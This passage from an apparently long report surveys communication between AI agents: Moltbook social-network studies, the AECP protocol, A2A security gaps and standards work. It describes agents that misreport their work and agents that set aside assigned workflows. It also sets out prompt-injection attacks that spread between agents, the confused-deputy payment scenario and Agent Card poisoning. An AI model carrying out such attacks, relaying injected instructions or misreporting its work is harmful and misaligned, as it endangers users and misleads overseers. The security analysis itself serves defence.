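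Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, while agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The first-day limits fit this conclusion well, but the March checklist fits it less well. The checklist made answering replies the top priority, yet post authors didn't take part more often in the four days for which there are data. Posting fell by almost half, although the instruction not to post without a reason set no numerical limit. Other things were changing at the time, including which agents were active, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of each rule.

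### Shared norms and a shared format

Feng and colleagues looked for norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. Software grouped similar posts, and a language model judged whether each group followed a clear norm. In 130 communities (68.8%), at least one group did.

But Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 863 communities with at least ten posts and found that 92.5% covered nearly every topic. The travel community contained no posts about travel. The two findings are compatible because a community can have a recurring type of post without having a common subject. Recurring posts may also come from similar instructions or spam, without agents learning norms from each other.

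Some of the groups counted as norms consisted of posts for mbc-20, a system for creating and trading digital tokens. These posts used a fixed format with fields for the protocol, operation, token and amount. They made up 57.2% of the 1.04 million posts in Feng and colleagues' data, with 356,389 on February 9 alone. Many agents adopted this structured message, but an agent could create tokens without a response from any other agent.

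Other agents complained about mbc-20. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed it in communities meant for other subjects, and 305 of those posts objected to it. The researchers call this norm enforcement, but complaints couldn't stop anyone from posting. Agents rarely used downvotes, which could have lowered a post's score. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posts received 19,340 downvotes and 3.16 million upvotes.

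The agents also showed little shared knowledge of the site. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

### Dependence on a few accounts

In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) used 1.54 million comments to map who commented on whom among 39,924 accounts. They found a densely connected core of 343 accounts (0.9%). They then removed accounts from the map and measured the largest group still linked by comments, as a share of its original size.

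| Accounts removed | Chosen at random | Most commented on | Most active commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Li, Li and Zhou, by contrast, found no lasting leaders. They ranked accounts by the attention they received each day, and the top accounts kept changing. Sodano and colleagues combined the whole period into one map, and their strongest result concerns accounts that *wrote* many comments. An account can connect thousands of others by commenting, even if none of them pay attention to it.

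Many of the busiest commenters were probably spam bots. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, two accounts wrote 18% of all comments. In Li's separate dataset, four accounts that posted within a second of each other wrote 32%. After Moltbook intervened, those four accounts' share fell to 0.5%, and the site kept running. The map of the network therefore depended on a few accounts much more than any useful exchange did.

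### A channel without a joint task

Moltbook delivered messages between agents, but it had no equivalent of A2A's tasks, which an agent can accept, reject or complete. An agent could promise in a comment to do something, but the site had no way to record the promise as an agreement or deal with an agent that broke it. Evidently, a shared channel doesn't produce joint work or binding agreements by itself, even with more than 100,000 agents on it.

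The data can't show how much the channel contributed to the agents' behavior. That would take a communication ablation, and there was no version of Moltbook without the channel. The low reply rates don't measure a coordination gap either, because few of the agents had a shared goal. An agent instructed to read a feed and perhaps comment has done its job once it comments, even if no one replies.

The agents on the wiki did have a common task. They were taking the same timed tests and used the pages to share questions and answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia found that the agents also developed common names and wording by copying what they could see. They had no special protocol, which suggests that a shared task can matter more than a purpose-built channel. But the wiki and Moltbook differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

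### Activity since the launch

Most agents soon stopped taking part. Among those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data on March 9. According to De Marzo and colleagues, the number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. Their crawler missed about 15% of new posts from June onward, which is far too few to explain the decline.

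By early October, only a few dozen new agents were becoming active each day, but the site still received about 10,000 posts and tens of thousands of comments daily. Most of the detailed findings on replies, norms and central accounts come from the first six weeks, so they may not describe the much smaller group of agents that remained.

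## Risks of relying on a shared protocol

A channel that lets agents share useful facts can also spread harmful instructions. Xue and colleagues tested this on coding teams in which one worker was already under an attacker's control. They built 20 cases from the programs in NL2Repo. In each, they gave the compromised worker a harmful code change, presented as necessary to keep the modules compatible, and told it to pass it on to its teammates.

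| Outcome | Team with free-form messages | Team with AECP |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction reached a teammate | 19 of 20 cases | 0 of 20 |
| A teammate made the harmful change | 8 of 20 cases | 0 of 20 |

The researchers ran every case three times with Claude Opus 4.6 and counted an outcome if it happened in any run. An outcome counted in eight cases could therefore have happened in anywhere from 8 to 24 of the 60 runs, so the risk in a single run may have been well below 40%.

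The zeros follow almost directly from AECP's design, because the compromised worker tried to send a message and AECP has no messages. The researchers didn't test instructions hidden in artifacts or shared code, and they warn against treating AECP as a defense against either. Those routes matter because a Knowledge Artifact contains a claim in ordinary language, which the harness shows to other workers. A harder test would use a compromised worker that knows how AECP works.

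### Why text from another agent can act as a command

A language model reads instructions and data as one text, whereas ordinary programs can take them through separate inputs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) traces prompt injection to this lack of separation. Developers can put markers around text they don't trust, but the model still has to infer which parts to obey.

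Requests from teammates are especially hard to screen because a cooperating agent is supposed to act on them. If Worker A reports that a function now needs a second input, Worker B should change its code, but a harmful request can look the same. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that resisted a malicious instruction given directly followed it when it came from another agent.

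The danger grows when agents have different powers. Suppose one agent reads a company's incoming mail and another makes its payments. The mail agent can't pay anyone, but it can ask the payment agent to. If the payment agent assumes that the mail agent's requests have already been approved, an outsider who misleads the mail agent may be able to trigger a payment. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, and *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) applies it to chains of agents that accept each other's instructions without checking their authority.

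An attacker who compromises one agent can reach others without access to the channel between them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the compromised agent passes the attacker's instruction on through its normal messages. The survey cites an experiment in which one manipulated image spread from a single agent to more than a million others. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent per round, this would take 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million.

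Fixed fields don't prevent prompt injection if a model reads their contents. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes systems that paste the text of an Agent Card, the file an A2A agent uses to describe itself, into a model's prompt. The model may then treat part of the description as an instruction.

Most of the proposed defenses rely less on the model's judgment. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) blames missing checks at the boundaries between agents, which software could supply. *When Child Inherits* proposes a registry of the resources each role may use. The payment agent's software could, for example, refuse any payment a person hasn't approved, however convincing the message. This limits the damage without requiring the model to recognize every bad request.

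### What authentication establishes

Authentication shows which account sent a message. If Ana gets a message from Ben's verified account saying that the train leaves at ten, Ben may still have misread the timetable, or someone else may have taken his phone.

Signing an Agent Card lets a client detect changes to the card, but both signing and checking the signature are optional. The *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents, describes them as independent settings, so a server can sign a card that no client ever verifies.

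Even a verified agent can behave badly. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that agents often trust their collaborators by default and that a malicious agent can build this trust over a long conversation. The group stresses that its findings don't reveal a flaw in A2A itself. Knowing an agent's identity still helps afterward, because a company can block the agent and find out who was responsible for it.

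### Gaps in the A2A specification

Other weaknesses come from the standard itself. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm that could occur even if every participant followed version 1.0 of A2A and turned on all its optional safeguards, including signed cards.

The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 statements, then used these to build a map of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 ways of moving between them. A model searched the map for weaknesses and proposed 17. An automated check rejected one. The researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and kept 11, discarding four that existing rules already prevented and one duplicate.

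They describe three of the gaps in detail and propose a fix for each:

| Gap | What could go wrong | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can list any skill on its card | A client sends confidential data to an agent that can't do the work | An independent body vouches for the skill, and clients check this before sensitive tasks |
| A context, which groups related tasks, has no owner | One client's information reaches another client | The server ties each context to the client that started it |
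| An agent knows only the agent that contacted it directly | In a chain of agents, a user can't tell which one is asking for permission | A signed record shows who started the task and who passed it on, and credentials work only for the intended agent |

The researchers tested these three with software that searches a simplified model of a system for ways to break a rule. The software found a way each time with A2A's existing protections, but found none after the researchers added the fix.

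That is good evidence that the specification leaves the gaps open, but it doesn't show how many real systems are exposed, because a careful developer can add an ownership check that A2A doesn't require. The method also can't show how many gaps it missed. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) complements this method by testing A2A systems with six kinds of attack. It also includes ordinary tasks, so it can show when a defense makes the agents less useful.

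### Valid messages with false content

A message can follow every rule of a protocol and still be wrong. A2A, for example, doesn't check results, so an agent can return a made-up result without triggering an error. Even the independent skill checks that Lotfi and colleagues propose would test an agent's abilities without checking its work on each task.

False messages also occur without an attacker. In CooperBench, one agent reported adding a check that was missing from the merged code, and in other studies agents built on their neighbors' errors. As a rough measure of how often claims fail a test, the attached tests in AECP's runs with Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo blocked 14% of workers' attempts to publish a finding, although some of those tests may have been faulty.

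The accuracy of untested findings depended on the worker who wrote them and the worker who read them. Recipients questioned an average of only 0.9 of the roughly 42 findings delivered per task, and the harness withdrew 0.2 after rerunning the tests. These counts could mean either that nearly all the findings were true or that recipients seldom checked them.

The best reply is that free-form messages can be just as false and are harder to check. Software can check a claim about a function by rerunning an attached test, but it can't check a paragraph of prose this way. I find no good counterargument for claims that a short test can settle, but many claims can't be settled like that.

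 A test can't easily settle whether a hotel is quiet or whether a supplier will deliver on time.

### One flaw in many systems

Suppose 100 companies connect their agents, and each connection method has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If each company builds its own, an average of one company will have a flaw, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same standard, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every company has the flaw.

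This risk is still mostly theoretical. The A2ABreak findings partly support it, because any system that does only what the specification requires inherits its gaps. But Lotfi and colleagues found those gaps through analysis, not by investigating a real failure that affected many companies. Choosing a different standard wouldn't remove the risk. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compared A2A with MCP, Agora and ANP and identified twelve protocol-level risks.

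Defenders of common standards can reply that a shared flaw is easier to find and fix. Few outsiders will study one company's private connector, while a single study of A2A can benefit everyone who uses it. Such studies are also getting cheap. One full pass of the A2ABreak method cost about $41 in model use, and a person verified each finding in about 15 minutes or less, so A2A's maintainers could repeat the analysis for every new version.

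The reply is more convincing about finding flaws than about fixing them, because a fix to the specification still has to reach each of the six official software kits Ghumare lists, and then each company's own system.

### Situations the designers did not foresee

Two of the eleven gaps in A2A concern waiting. The specification sets no time limit on a task that has paused for information or permission, so the task can stay paused forever. Agents that delegate work in a circle can also end up waiting for each other, as in the dining philosophers problem. Both findings come from analyzing the specification, not from observing deadlocks in running agents.

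Experiments with other rules have produced this type of failure, even though each rule made sense for the situation it was designed for. Hayler and colleagues' shared principles left more agents stranded in Brittle Bridge. Under Nikolaev's flexible claims, about half of the coding runs ended because agents made edits they hadn't listed.

Designers can fix known problems, for instance with time limits, and Bollig and colleagues' method rules out deadlock in exchanges that a developer can write down in advance. For other problems, designers could let agents depart from a rule that doesn't fit. This is also risky. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that agents that cooperate repeatedly may set aside the workflow they were given.

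### When structure costs more than it returns

Protocols use up computation, and a better model may need them less. If protocols mask a missing skill, as Khatua and colleagues argue, a model that acquires the skill has less to gain from them. AECP's results on Doc2Repo fit this idea loosely:

| Model | One agent | AECP team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.57 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.55 | 0.66 | +0.11 |
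| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.01 |

The two models that did best alone gained least from the team. With Opus 4.8, the team used 17% more tokens than the single agent for no visible benefit. But four models on one benchmark are too few to establish that stronger models gain less from a team. The differences for the two Opus models are also within the normal variation between runs, and Opus 4.8 did slightly better with AECP on NL2Repo.

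One reply is that people will give better models larger tasks, and AECP helped most on the largest programs. Developers can also use structure only where it helps. For example, letting AECP's leader choose the number of workers cut the average time on NL2Repo by 18.6% without lowering the score.

Some structure also remains useful however capable models become. Two companies whose agents make a deal will want a record of the terms. In a setting like ParallACT, no single agent has all the requests, so an agent can't avoid coordination by doing the whole job itself.

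### Who maintains and tests the standards

A technical steering committee within the Linux Foundation maintains A2A. Lotfi and colleagues reported the gaps in context ownership and identity to the project, and the committee is working with them on changes to the specification. The project also has a kit for testing whether different software works together. Outside analysis still matters because these tests can catch a program that breaks the rules but can't be expected to catch gaps in the rules themselves.

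In February 2026, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which commits it to supporting industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST has not written a rival protocol, but it has since argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them.

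*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles. It was published in October, after an earlier NIST paper received more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have only the access it needs, for a limited time, and its owner should be able to withdraw that access. People should be involved when the stakes are high, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

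The principles also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Preventing a confused deputy takes several of the principles at once. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The principles are still goals that haven't been tested as a system, and NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

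International bodies are working on other parts of the problem. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists eight organizations and finds less duplication than one might expect between the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF, which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, has a group developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites.

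The IETF also considered a new group on communication between agents at a meeting in Vienna on July 23, 2026. The draft IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record these non-binding shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 |
| Should it form a group with the proposed charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
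| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

The chairs said that such a group could coordinate with A2A and MCP but couldn't direct them. One participant asked why the people behind those protocols would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Another doubted that anyone had shown how to pass authorization safely along a chain of agents, a problem close to the identity gap in A2A. A third asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework.

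One participant also asked who would cover the lasting link between an agent and its owner. Login credentials expire and sessions end, so a record of an agent's actions does little to establish responsibility unless someone can later identify the owner. Participants expected other IETF groups to handle identity, but those groups deal mainly with credentials for running agents.
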